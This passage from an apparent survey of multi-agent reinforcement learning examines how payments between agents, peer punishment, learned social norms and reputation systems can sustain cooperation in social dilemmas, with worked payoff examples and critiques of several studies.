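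In their main example, two players can each contribute one unit to a public good, at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3. Each player gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, the contributor gets −1 and the free-rider gets 4. A player who free-rides on a contributor therefore gains 2, while the other loses 3, so a payment between 2 and 3 seems to benefit both. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, neither can gain by not contributing.

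But the first player can do better with a different promise. Suppose it offers the second player 1.1 for each unit that either of them contributes, while the second player keeps its promise of 2. The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second contributes | Second doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First contributes | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| First doesn't | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

The first player now does better by not contributing, whatever the second does. The second player's best reply is to contribute, which earns it 0.1 instead of 0. The first player has committed itself to free-riding by promising to give back over half of the reward it would get for contributing. It ends up with 2.9 instead of 2.

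The simple calculation misses this because it considers one offer at a time and takes the payer's own behaviour as given. When both players make offers, each can cancel the other's promise by promising the same amount back, and then add any further promises it likes. So neither will accept less than it could get if it were the only one making promises. In this game that is 3 each, or 6 together, but the game can yield at most 4. Jackson and Wilkie show that players choose their promises at random in every equilibrium, and that these equilibria are inefficient.

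The result doesn't cover every prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods example, the first contribution raises the combined payoff by 3 and the second by only 1, so a player has an incentive to buy the other's contribution and withhold its own. In the running game, each act of cooperation adds 1. If only one player could make promises, it could pay the other slightly more than 1 to cooperate, defect itself and keep just under 2, which is no better than mutual cooperation. Cooperation can therefore survive in the running game under Jackson and Wilkie's conditions, but it could not if a lone defector got 3.1 instead of 3.

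Tewolde and colleagues cite the result as if it ruled out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma generally. That claim is too strong even for the game they test. They also mention later work by Yamada (2003) and by Geffner and colleagues (2025) on payments made in increments or only once the other side has accepted.

Jackson and Wilkie's result doesn't contradict the LIO proof either. An LIO agent's payments can depend on what the others are doing but not on its own current action, so it cannot commit to free-riding as the first player does in the table. Jackson and Wilkie point out that earlier models with similar limits on payments also reached efficient outcomes. Agents may cooperate more when they can make fewer kinds of promise, but somebody has to impose that limit.

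### Who pays in a larger group

Binding promises are more useful with three or more players, because cancelling them becomes expensive. Suppose a player promises a large sum M to each of two others if it ever free-rides. Either recipient would have to promise 2M back to undo this commitment, but would receive only M. Jackson and Wilkie prove that with at least three players, promises can support any outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as in some Nash equilibrium without promises. A third party with no stake in the game can serve as the extra player, in effect by holding a deposit. But every Nash equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium, including the one in which everybody defects. The proof assumes that players don't form coalitions, because all but one of them could together undo the remaining player's promises.

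A more basic problem for learning agents that pay only for what benefits them is that paying for cooperation can itself become a public good. In a public goods game with six agents and r = 1.5, a contribution costs the contributor 0.75 and gives each of the others 0.25. No other agent would pay 0.75 alone to gain 0.25. At least four of the other five would have to split the cost for those paying to gain, and each would rather be the one who doesn't pay.

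There is little evidence so far on how LIO handles this problem. Yang and colleagues report that it reached the best total reward in an Escape Room with five agents, including three pullers, but an agent that gets through the door gains 10, enough to pay all three pullers by itself.

### Exploitation through payments

When Yang and colleagues paired an LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the ordinary learner cooperated and the LIO agent defected. Their combined payoff was about 3 on the running game's scale, compared with about 4 for two LIO agents. The ordinary learner still does better than under mutual defection if the LIO agent keeps paying it more than 1, though most of the gain may go to the LIO agent. If the payments stop, the ordinary learner gets 0 for as long as it cooperates alone.

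A learner that follows its gradient exactly would then return to defecting, but with a step size of 0.01 this takes 100 rounds, over which it loses about 50 in total. Real learners can be slower because they explore less as training goes on. In the asymmetric Escape Room, the agent at the lever averaged a reward below zero, less than it would have got by never moving. Yang and colleagues explain that it had settled into pulling the lever, so the payer no longer had to compensate it for the penalty every time.

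Chelărescu measures exploitation as the return an agent would have earned among independent learners minus what it actually earned, including payments, or zero if that difference is negative. He changed the reward at the door from 10 to 1.1. With a reward of 10, independent learners both go to the door and lose 1, so the measure doesn't count an unpaid lever-puller as exploited. With 1.1, they learn to stay put and get 0. In this version, one of two LIO agents ended up collecting the reward while the other kept pulling the lever after the payments had stopped, which the measure counts as exploitation.

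As a remedy, Chelărescu let agents refuse payments. A refused payment had no effect on the recipient's learning but still cost the sender. This reduced both exploitation and cooperation. Neither agent managed to pay the other enough to keep it at the lever, and both went back to doing nothing.

This was a hard test for the remedy because pulling the lever gives a reward of −1 and opening the door gives 1.1, so only payments between 1 and 1.1 benefit both agents. A reward of 10 for opening the door would have left far more room for error. The agents also had to learn when to refuse payments by ordinary reinforcement learning. This has the same weakness as gifting, because refusing helps only after the payer has learned to offer more. Chelărescu suggested giving recipients a refusal function that looks ahead through a learning step, as the payment function does, but did not test it.

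Recipients can also exploit payers. In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues tested an apple-picking LIO agent at intervals against scripted partners. At several points in the first 35,000 episodes, it paid much more for successful cleaning than for a cleaning beam that missed the waste. After 40,000 episodes it was paying for misses too, probably because its training partner had stopped missing and it had forgotten the difference. A partner that learned this could have collected payments without cleaning anything.

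### What a payer has to know

A payer and a planner that use the meta-gradient need the same kind of knowledge about how others learn.

| Who gives the incentives | What it must know about the others' learning | What it must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Gifting agent | Nothing | Its own reward, and the action it wants to reward |
| LIO agent, exact version | Policy parameters and gradients | What the others do, and its own reward |
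| LIO agent with estimated models | That the others use reinforcement learning | The others' observations, actions and rewards |
| Meta-gradient planner | Policy parameters and gradients | Every agent's actions and the group's welfare |
| IQ-Flow planner | Nothing | Every agent's observations, actions and rewards |

The estimated version of LIO fits a model of every other agent's policy to what that agent saw and did, then simulates the agent's next learning step and adjusts the payments accordingly. Yang and colleagues argue that any rational payer would need this information anyway. That seems too strong, since a payer in the running game that knew only what its partner did could raise its offer until the partner cooperated. The slow gifting agent in the lopsided Escape Room worked in much the same way.

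The planner's disadvantage is that it must know what counts as welfare, and hence how well every agent is doing, whereas an agent that pays others can judge its payments by its own reward. But a planner for ten agents needs only ten models, while ten agents that all model one another need 90. Those models also go out of date faster, because each agent's payments change the rewards that the others are learning from. Yang and colleagues leave open how to analyse this process outside simple matrix games.

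A payer could use Guresti and colleagues' approach to set payments for the actions it benefits from, without modelling how its partner learns. But it would still need to know its partner's rewards, and a partner that expects to be paid has a reason to exaggerate how much reward it loses by cooperating.

LIO also depends on the recipient's developer, because its payments are numbers added directly to the reward from which the recipient learns. A firm would take a risk by letting a rival's agent change its agent's reward this way. Money would be safer, provided that the recipient's reward already depends on it. Tewolde and colleagues note that some things of value cannot be transferred, because they are worth much less to the recipient than to the giver.

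## Agents that punish one another

An agent can also get its partner to cooperate by punishing defection. In the running game, a fine of more than 1 that is sure to be imposed removes the gain from defecting, just as a planner's fine does, and it reduces nobody's payoff once nobody defects.

In peer punishment, an agent gives up some of its own payoff to lower another's. This is wasteful at first. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) points out that the punisher and the target both lose value and nobody receives it.

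The cost also leads agents to stop punishing. Suppose each agent in the running game punishes defection with probability z, at a cost of 1 to itself and f to the defector. The slope of the partner's payoff in its probability of cooperating, q, is fz − 1, so the partner learns to cooperate while z is above 1/f. But the slope of the punisher's payoff in z is −(1 − q), so the punisher learns to punish less as long as the partner sometimes defects.

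The outcome depends on whether the agents learn to cooperate before they learn to stop punishing. Suppose both agents start with z and q at 0.5 and learn with a step size of 0.01. If f is 3, cooperation peaks at about 59%, then declines as punishment dies out. If f is 5, both agents always cooperate after about 43 rounds, and z stops falling at 0.4 because neither agent defects any more. But if each agent keeps defecting in 5% of rounds to experiment, z continues to fall by 0.0005 a round. After another 400 rounds it reaches 0.2, and the threat of punishment no longer outweighs the gain from defecting.

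### Leaving the cost to somebody else

Larger groups add another difficulty. Suppose each of three agents plays the running game against both of the others and chooses one action for both games. A lone defector gains 2 in total. A fine of 3 outweighs this gain and costs the punisher 1.

| | Cooperator that punishes | Other cooperator | Third agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperate | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
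| Third agent defects, nobody punishes | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Third agent defects, one agent punishes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

If the defector then starts cooperating, both cooperators gain 2 a round. Within a round, the punisher recovers the reward it gave up to punish, but the other cooperator gets the same benefit without giving anything up. An agent that cooperates but leaves punishing to others is a second-order free-rider. If every cooperator waits for another to punish, defecting becomes profitable again. As with gifts, the benefit comes only after the target has learned, so independent learners may not punish even when they would recover the reward they gave up.

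The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed that agents should also punish those who fail to punish a defector. That requires them to see who had a chance to punish and didn't, and this punishment also lowers the payoff of whoever carries it out. A group can instead fund an institution that punishes. The language-model agents in *Internal vs. External* (2026) left punishment to an authority in all 30 of their deliberations about rules, and never proposed that agents give up some of their own payoff to punish one another.

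### Retaliation and punished cooperators

A punished agent may punish back. If an agent loses 1 by imposing a fine of 3, one such exchange leaves each agent 4 worse off, which is twice what it earns from a round of mutual cooperation. Retaliation can still benefit a defector if it teaches the other agent to stop punishing, because the defector then keeps its extra 1 in every round in which its partner cooperates. The prospect of retaliation gives bystanders another reason to leave punishment to others.

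Some punishment hits cooperators. Agents may be experimenting or retaliating, or they may want a competitor out of the way, as in the original Harvest. If agents punish defection with probability z_D and cooperation with probability z_C, the slope of an agent's payoff in its probability of cooperating is

f(z_D − z_C) − 1.

Punishment encourages cooperation only through the difference between the probability of punishing defection and the probability of punishing cooperation. Suppose agents punish 60% of defections and 40% of cooperative acts. With a fine of 3, the slope is −0.4, so they learn to defect despite the punishment. A design for peer punishment has to give agents a reason to punish and direct the punishment at defectors.

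### Fines that go to the punisher

*Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021) supplies the missing reason to punish by giving the fine to the punisher. Agents are paired at random in each round. Each agent chooses whether to cooperate and can also name one action to penalise, either cooperating or defecting. If its partner takes that action, the fine moves from the partner to the agent. Punishers lose no reward by penalising, so an agent that declines to penalise only gives up fines it might have collected.

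The agents were independent Q-learners. In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs 0.5, a fine of 2 led them to consistent mutual cooperation after about 500 of 4,000 rounds. Without fines, some runs ended in mutual defection. Schmid and colleagues then tested groups of 32, 64 and 128 agents in a public goods game with r = 2. Cooperation exceeded 90% in every group when agents could fine one another, and stayed low and unstable when they couldn't.

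However, an agent can earn just as much from fining cooperators as from fining defectors. In the running game with a fine F above 1, if the partner cooperates with probability q, naming defection earns an average of F(1 − q) and naming cooperation earns Fq. Naming cooperation therefore earns more once the partner cooperates more than half of the time. But if agents penalise cooperation, defecting earns more, and then penalising defection earns more again. In the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, both agents cooperate with probability 1/2.

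Some of the learners fined cooperators. In the group of 64 with a fine of 160, about 50 agents cooperated and penalised defection, about 10 cooperated and penalised cooperation, and about 4 defected and penalised cooperation. With this mix, an agent earns about 150 a round on average by penalising cooperation and about 10 by penalising defection, so most of the group gave up a much larger income.

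Schmid and colleagues also found no stable equilibrium when they analysed the two-player game, and suggest that the agents may settle on cooperation because they explore less and less. That seems plausible, but it makes the result hard to rely on, because learners that kept exploring might discover that fining cooperators earns them more. The fines were also very large. In the group of 64, the smallest fine tested was 50, while contributing costs an agent slightly less than 1.

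### Victims, bystanders and a choice of partner

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) compares direct punishment, in which the two players in a game may punish each other, with third-party punishment, in which an uninvolved agent judges each player. An agent that punishes a cooperator loses a large amount of reward. The study tests six combinations of mechanisms, some of which let agents choose their partners by reputation.

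Most of the experiments used five agents, each a separate Q-learner that used a neural network for its estimates. An episode proceeded as follows:

1. Each agent chose a partner after seeing everyone's reputation, or received one at random. A chosen agent could not refuse, so popular agents played more often.
2. The pairs played a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating raised an agent's reputation by 1 and defecting lowered it by 1.
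3. The agents entitled to punish then decided whether to do so. Punishing a defector raised the punisher's reputation by 2, and punishing a cooperator lowered it by 3.
4. The agents repeated the game and the punishment for ten rounds.

A punished agent lost 3. The punisher lost 10, but received a reward if its target had defected. This reward was 7 under one scheme, for a net loss of 3, and 12 under the other, for a net gain of 2.

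None of the six combinations produced cooperation when punishing a defector lowered the punisher's payoff by a net 3, but all of them did when it raised the payoff by a net 2. Dasgupta and Musolesi had expected reputation and partner selection to make up for the loss under the first scheme. A better reputation could bring a punisher more games, but this wasn't enough to make punishment worthwhile.

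Under the profitable scheme, third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment. Partner selection helped the groups with direct punishment, though agents still defected in about 10% of their choices. Groups that used both forms of punishment cooperated the most but earned the least.

Exploration may explain part of that loss. The agents always made at least 20% of their punishment decisions at random. A random decision is to punish half the time, so even agents that had learned never to punish cooperators would do so about 10% of the time. Each such mistake lowers the pair's combined reward by 13, or an average of 1.3 per decision, and groups with both forms of punishment make twice as many of these decisions. Agents that explored less might have kept more of the gains from cooperation.

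The profitable scheme isn't fully decentralised either. The agents decide whether to punish, but something outside the group must identify who defected and reward only those who punish defectors. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare it to legal systems in which a central institution defines offences and private individuals enforce the rules in return for the offender's property.

### Learning what the group disapproves of

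The agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) have no outside judge and learn what to punish by observing what the others punish. When another agent is within range of its beam, an agent can disapprove by firing or approve by not firing. Every agent sees a public record of these decisions and of what the deciding agent saw just before each one.

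Each agent trains its own classifier on the record. For a situation c, the classifier gives a value Ψ(c) between 0 and 1, which is higher if the group is more likely to disapprove. Training minimises

L = −(1/P) Σ log Ψ(c) − (1/P′) Σ log(1 − Ψ(c)),

where the first sum runs over P situations that led to punishment and the second over P′ situations that didn't. The agent then receives an added reward, which depends on whether its punishment agrees with the classifier:

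- If it punishes and Ψ(c) is at least 0.5, it gains α.
- If it punishes and Ψ(c) is below 0.5, it loses β.
- If it does not punish, it gets nothing extra.

β was twice α in the main experiments. The agent learns from the sum of this reward and its ordinary one, so it has a motive to punish what the group punishes and to avoid being punished itself.

The researchers tested the design in two worlds where agents must agree on which work to do and also share it. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Berries of a given colour grow faster the more patches that colour occupies, so the group does best by planting one colour. Half of the agents get a reward of 2 for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. Every agent would rather eat than plant. The second world is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution,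 where apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning one kind.

In both worlds, an agent takes on the colour of the work it last did and can turn grey if it eats without working. Other agents can therefore recognise a free-rider without having watched it. The first hit from the beam freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark remains reduces the target's reward by 10 and removes the target for 25 steps.

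Vinitsky and colleagues compared these agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm but had no classifier or added reward. The agents with classifiers earned higher returns in both Allelopathic Harvest and Cleanup. These returns include the losses from being punished but not the added reward. In Allelopathic Harvest, the agents with classifiers planted more of a single colour, which covered over half of the patches on average. In Cleanup, they concentrated on one kind of pollution.

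The gains came from a change in targets, not from less shooting. The number of hits was about the same as without classifiers in Allelopathic Harvest and higher in Cleanup, but agents with classifiers were more likely to shoot free-riders than to shoot agents that planted the dominant colour. This is the difference z_D − z_C from the running game, and it gives a free-rider a clear reason to start planting.

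The researchers normally stopped training the classifier after a fixed number of steps. When they let it keep learning in further Cleanup tests, returns rose early and then fell quickly. They suggest that the classifier may lose its ability to detect free-riding once nobody free-rides, or may learn from punishment that still hits cooperators by accident. Setting α and β equal lowered returns slightly.

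Agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but not as well as agents with the full record. The design is therefore only partly decentralised. Each agent judges and punishes on its own, without access to the others' rewards or policies, but the method works best when all agents can see every sanction. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the record to gossip or to a database that all self-driving cars can read and write. Someone would have to maintain such a database, as with a public reputation record.

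The added reward also has a limit: it solves second-order free-riding only for agents whose developers build it in. As with built-in envy, each owner would do better to leave it out and let other firms' agents spend time punishing.

### How a group settles on a bad norm

The classifier learns only which behaviour gets punished, not whether that behaviour did any harm. The two sums in L carry equal weight however rare punishment is, so a perfectly trained classifier gives a value above 0.5 to any behaviour that agents punish more often than average. Suppose agents shoot 2% of those within range overall, but by chance shoot 3% of those that have just planted red berries. The classifier then marks red planting as disapproved, although 97% of it goes unpunished. From then on, agents gain α for shooting red planters and lose β for shooting most others, which reinforces a pattern that arose by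 chance.

In some runs of Allelopathic Harvest, the group settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. An agent that switches to red in an all-blue field risks being shot, and its red berries hardly grow because there are so few of them. Every berry is worth 1 in an all-blue field, compared with an average of 1.5 in an all-red field if both halves of the group eat equally, so the group loses a third of the possible reward by settling on blue.

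Even this norm can be better than none. With the growth rates that Vinitsky and colleagues used, empty patches of a single colour produce berries three times as fast as an even mixture of three colours. Berries from the mixture would have to be worth three times as much to make up for this, and none is worth more than 2.

A norm can also make everyone worse off than having no norm. If agents in the running game happen to punish cooperation slightly more often than defection, their classifiers will label cooperation as disapproved. The added reward then widens the difference, z_D − z_C becomes negative, and cooperating reduces an agent's reward by more than the original 1. One agent can't easily reverse this, because it loses β every time it punishes a defector. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that some games might lead their agents only to harmful or deeply unfair norms. They add that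 the effort of enforcing a norm may not be worthwhile even if the norm is useful.

### Punishing less when it doesn't work

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, tried to reduce the waste by having agents stop punishing when it has no effect. Their method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), needs no public record. It works in four steps:

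1. Each agent trains a network to predict which action by another agent would hurt it most. The network gives each possible action a probability σ(a), which is higher for more harmful actions. An action counts as a defection if σ(a) exceeds 1 divided by the number of possible actions.
2. The agent counts each other agent's defections in successive windows of time. Broadly, it judges punishment ineffective in a window if defections remained common and did not fall. It then punishes with a probability of 1 minus the share of past windows in which punishment was ineffective.
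3. The severity w is σ(a) divided by the highest probability the network gives to any action. The punisher pays wc and the target loses wδ, where c and δ are the full cost and the full fine.
4. Each agent learns how to act in the game from its reward minus these costs and fines.

In a public goods game with partial contributions, the trained network punished lower contributions more severely. The severity was 1 for contributing nothing, 0.79 and 0.70 for the two partial contributions, and 0 for contributing in full.

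Tang and colleagues also prove that their agents reach mutual cooperation in a public goods game with n agents, each of which can contribute an amount e. If all the others punish a defector, the slope of its payoff in its probability of contributing is

er/n − e + (n − 1)δ.

With five agents, e = 1 and r = 3, this is positive if δ is above 0.1. In simulations, agents cooperated fully at every punishment cost up to 1.4 when δ was at least 0.3. When δ was 0.2, they cooperated fully only if the punishment cost was at most 0.4.

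The cost c doesn't appear in the slope because a fixed rule decides when agents punish, so an agent bears the same cost of punishing others whether or not it contributes. The rule also avoids second-order free-riding, since agents can't learn to leave punishment to others. Tang and colleagues object that Schmid and colleagues' method unrealistically lets punishers profit, but Tang and colleagues' own method relies on owners to accept a rule that makes their agents bear the cost of punishing.

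The main experiments used Coins and three other worlds. In a snowdrift game, clearing snow lowers one agent's reward by 4 and gives all four agents 6. In a stag hunt, agents must join forces to catch the larger prey. In Foraging, some of the 12 agents can pick forbidden berries, which permanently lowers the value of the others' berries. The table compares the full method with two altered versions, each averaged over five runs.

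| World | APC | Always punishing a detected defection | With an untrained network in place of the trained one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 24.63 | 24.62 | 0.01 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 119.5 | 31.8 |
| Stag hunt | 18.96 | 18.96 | 0.01 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 438.8 | 60.6 |

These figures are the group's rewards from the game before deducting fines and punishment costs, so they don't measure how much reward the group lost by punishing. They show that identifying defectors mattered far more than adjusting the probability of punishment. Tang and colleagues explain that when all the agents used the method, they soon learned to avoid punishment, so even agents that always punished defections rarely had to. Adjusting the probability could therefore remove little waste.

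The adaptive rule does reduce the payoff an agent loses when it faces an opponent that ignores fines. The probability of punishing an opponent that always defects falls to one half after three windows and to 0.1 after eleven. An agent without this rule keeps punishing, with no reduction in its losses and no effect on the opponent. But the adaptive agent loses less because it punishes less often, and the opponent keeps defecting.

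An opponent that can foresee this has a reason to keep defecting. If the fine in the running game is 1.1, a defector that holds out for three windows faces an average fine of 0.55, which is less than the 1 it gains by defecting, and the fine keeps shrinking as long as it defects. Tang and colleagues tested their agents against scripted opponents and ordinary learners, but not against an opponent trained to keep defecting until the punisher gave up.

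Tang and colleagues' comparisons also suggest that rewards for punishing can distract agents from the game. In Coins, a pair of agents using a norm-learning method like that of Vinitsky and colleagues learned to punish every action and never learned to collect coins. With Schmid and colleagues' method, agents did worse than ordinary independent learners in three of the four worlds. They ran these rival methods themselves, in worlds the methods were not designed for, so the comparison is better evidence of how easily such rewards go wrong than of how well they can work.

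## Reputation

Instead of paying to fine a defector, an agent can make it worse off by refusing to cooperate with it. In the running game, refusing raises an agent's payoff by 1 and lowers its partner's by 2. But in a large group agents often meet strangers, and a defector can move on to a new partner before the last one responds. Reputation is information about an agent's past conduct that its later partners can act on, so it makes moving on less useful. Biologists call it indirect reciprocity when an agent helps one partner and others who know about it return the help.

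### How far a record has to reach

Suppose an agent meets a new partner in every round of the running game, and play continues after each round with probability d. Everyone else cooperates with partners that have a clean record and defects on known defectors. Once the agent has defected, each later partner knows about it with probability q.

An agent with a permanent bad record has nothing left to protect, so it keeps defecting. This saves it 1 in every round, and it loses 2 in each later round in which its partner knows. Play lasts 1/(1 − d) rounds on average, of which d/(1 − d) come after the first. Cooperating therefore pays if

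2q·d/(1 − d) ≥ 1/(1 − d), which means dq ≥ 1/2.

If play continues after each round with probability d = 0.8, it lasts five rounds on average. A defector then saves 5 in total and loses 8q, where q is the share of later partners the record reaches, so the record must reach at least 62.5% of them to deter defection. If d is below 1/2, even a record that reaches every later partner does not deter defection.

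This calculation assumes that a bad record is permanent and that defecting on a known defector doesn't harm an agent's own record. The threshold is the same if a record shows only an agent's last act, because a defection then gains the agent 1 now and loses it 2 in the next round with probability dq. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the equivalent condition for Q-learners with such a record. If cooperating takes c from an agent and gives its partner b, treating partners according to their records is stable when γq > c/b, where γ is the weight a learner gives to the next round's reward. In the running game, c/b is 1/2.

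The calculation also assumes that everyone acts on the record. If only a share s of partners do, a defection hurts the defector only when the next partner both knows about it and acts on it, so dqs must be at least 1/2.

### Judging a defection

The second assumption depends on how the group judges conduct. The table shows three commonly studied rules, each of which gives an agent a good or bad record after every meeting.

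| What the agent did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with a good partner | Good | Good | Good |
| Defected on a good partner | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Cooperated with a bad partner | Good | Good | Bad |
| Defected on a bad partner | Bad | Good | Good |

Image scoring is the simplest rule because it ignores the partner's record, but it harms agents that refuse to help defectors. Such an agent saves 1 by refusing but gets a bad record, which makes it lose 2 in the next round with probability dq. If dq is above 1/2, it does better to cooperate with the defector. A record that reaches enough partners to deter defection therefore also deters agents from refusing defectors, and once nobody refuses them, defecting again becomes the better choice. This problem does not arise in Geng and colleagues' result because their agents always defect on bad partners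 and learn only how to treat good ones.

Image scoring is also vulnerable to mistakes. Suppose every agent cooperates with good partners and defects on bad ones. Under image scoring, each agent leaves a meeting with the record its partner had on arrival, so bad records pass between agents and never disappear. If the record-keeper enters the wrong label 1% of the time, the share of bad records eventually climbs to half, and so does the share of defections. Under simple standing or stern judging, the same agents leave every meeting with a good record unless the keeper makes a mistake, so only 1% of records are bad.

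Simple standing and stern judging belong to the "leading eight", a set of judging rules and matching strategies that evolutionary theorists found could sustain cooperation. All eight excuse a good agent for defecting on a bad one. Geng and colleagues show that Q-learners can sustain each of them if every record is visible and γ > c/b. In their simulations, agents that started out always defecting could reach each of the eight.

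### Learners that ignore a good record

Other learners have failed to reach high levels of cooperation. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) gave ten Q-learners a public record that followed stern judging, with one wrong entry in a thousand. Each agent saw its partner's record and chose whether to cooperate. The benefit of cooperating was five times its cost, and the learners gave the next round's reward a weight of 0.99, far above the threshold of 1/5. Models in which agents copy successful peers predict 70% to 75% cooperation, but the Q-learners cooperated hardly more than they did under a rule that labelled everyone bad. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, they reached only about 40%.

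Anastassacos and colleagues explain that defection remains an equilibrium even under a good rule. Under stern judging, for example, if everyone defects, an agent gets a good record whenever its last partner had a bad one, so about half the defectors have a good record at any time. A learner that cooperates with "good" partners in such a group lowers its own payoff and gets nothing back.

The researchers then added agents that always cooperated with good partners and defected against bad ones. Cooperation rose suddenly once these fixed agents made up 20% of the group. This matches the condition on s almost exactly. When the benefit is five times the cost, at least 0.2/0.99, or about 20%, of an agent's partners must act on its record. In a group of ten, two fixed agents make up 22% of a learner's possible partners, while one makes up only 11%. In the running game, where the benefit is only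 twice the cost, more than half of an agent's partners must act on its record.

A second remedy trained each agent on a weighted mix of its actual payoff and the payoff it would get from meeting a copy of itself. Cooperation reached at most 75%, because some agents cooperated with partners labelled "good" and others with partners labelled "bad". The added reward doesn't help agents agree on what the labels mean. It may also have worked partly without the records. If an agent's copy makes the same choice as the agent, cooperating loses 1 in the real meeting and gains 4 in the imagined one, so with a weight just above one fifth on the imagined meeting, unconditional cooperation would earn more than defection. With a suitable weight, making 5% of the agents fixed was enough for at least 90% cooperation.

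The task became much harder when the agents also had to keep the records. A randomly chosen third agent now judged each meeting and received no reward for it. With half of the population fixed, the learners cooperated only 30% of the time, and adding the second remedy raised this to 80%. They settled on image scoring in three-quarters of cases. Its weakness may have done little damage here because the fixed agents kept refusing bad partners even when this reduced their own rewards.

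Reputation seems to need support from something else in other settings too. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's study, a better reputation didn't make up for what agents lost by punishing. Reputation also gave weak results among the language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested.

### A built-in concern for reputation

One can also make agents care about their reputation directly. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, did this in Cleanup with groups of five. Each agent's reward for eating apples was supplemented by

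−α·max(c̄ − c, 0) − β·max(c − c̄, 0),

where c is the amount of waste the agent has cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. The formula resembles the one for envy and guilt, but it compares work rather than reward. The penalty for cleaning less than average was about 15 times as heavy as the penalty for cleaning more.

The researchers compared groups whose members could tell one another apart with groups whose members looked nearly identical. Identifiable agents cleaned more and collected more apples. They also took turns at the river instead of each cleaning its own stretch, and earnings were higher in groups that took turns more. The researchers then had 120 people play the same game and found the same differences between identifiable and anonymous groups. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025)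 describes the same contrast with a newer model.

The human results are better evidence that reputation can sustain cooperation, because nobody added a penalty to the players' scores. The artificial agents cleaned because their reward fell when they cleaned less than average, whether or not the others treated them differently for it. An agent's owner would gain by removing this penalty, as with built-in guilt.

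### Agents that learn to judge

In more recent designs, agents learn how to judge one another instead of receiving a rule. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 400 agents on a grid, where each played against its four neighbours. Every agent has one policy for choosing whether to cooperate and another for giving its neighbours a score between 0 and 1. If an agent's payoff is r and its average score over time is P, it learns from

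βr + (1 − β)Pr.

In the running game with β = 0.5, an agent that defects against a cooperator and gets a score of 0 learns from a reward of 1.5 instead of 3. A cooperator with a score of 1 keeps its reward of 2. But against a defector, defecting still gives a reward of 0.5 and cooperating gives 0, so the scores turn the game into a Stag Hunt.

The agents learn to score through a look-ahead like the one in LIO, in which agents learn what rewards to give one another. After its neighbours have learned from the scores, an agent checks how well it does against them and adjusts its scoring. It is also penalised when its score for an agent differs from the scores others give that agent.

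Ren and colleagues tested this in a prisoner's dilemma where each agent gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1.3 and a lone cooperator gets −0.3. Agents cooperated 98% of the time when the scores changed their reward, but never when they could only see the scores. When a lone defector got only 1.1 and a lone cooperator got −0.1, seeing the scores was enough for 95% cooperation. A mild penalty for disagreement worked best. When the temptation to defect was strongest, giving agreement as much weight as reward produced the least cooperation of any weight they tried.

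Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, point out a flaw in multiplying payoffs by reputation. An exploited cooperator has a negative payoff, and a good reputation increases that loss. Their method, COOPER, leaves the rewards unchanged. Each agent combines what its neighbours report about a partner with its last two meetings with that partner, then decides whether to cooperate. COOPER trains all of these steps on the payoffs from the game, with an added term that draws each agent's opinions towards its neighbours'.

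Ten COOPER agents learned to cooperate in a game where helping reduced an agent's payoff by 0.3 and raised its partner's by 0.5. Cooperation fell noticeably without gossip and never emerged without the agents' own experience, presumably because gossip is worthless if nobody contributes first-hand information. The habits they learned looked nothing like the leading eight. When every agent could gossip with every other, agents tended to defect against partners they had cooperated with before and cooperate with those they had defected against. Since the same agents kept meeting, some of the cooperation may be due to direct reciprocity between pairs rather than reputation.

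COOPER also learned to take advantage of differences in how other agents judged it. In a mixed group, it cooperated with agents that watched its record and defected slightly more often against agents that cooperated unconditionally. It didn't fully exploit the unconditional cooperators, because other agents would have learned of its defections.

Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, offer an explanation for why ordinary learners struggle to learn from reputation effects. An act changes an agent's record, which changes how several later partners behave and therefore what the agent can earn. A learner that sees only its total reward can hardly trace the effect back to the act. Their agent instead fits a model of each partner from public observations and computes the gradient of its own future reward through this whole chain of effects. It chooses both how much to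 give its partners and what to report about them.

This agent reached 99% of the payoff available under full cooperation against one opponent that cooperated more when records were good and one that always defected. Standard methods learned to give almost nothing to anyone. When each pair met only once in each role, so that only reputation could reward cooperation, the agent reached only 79% and its reports no longer distinguished between good and bad conduct. The opponents had fixed strategies, so the problem was much easier than the one Anastassacos and colleagues set, where every agent's response to a record kept changing.

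### One public record or many private opinions

One advantage of a single public record is that all agents share its mistakes. If the keeper wrongly labels an agent bad, everybody refuses to cooperate with it and understands why others do the same. With private opinions, an agent that refuses a partner it considers bad looks like an ordinary defector to anyone who considers that partner good. *We both think you did wrong* (2023) describes how one disagreement can damage other agents' reputations and cause further disagreements.

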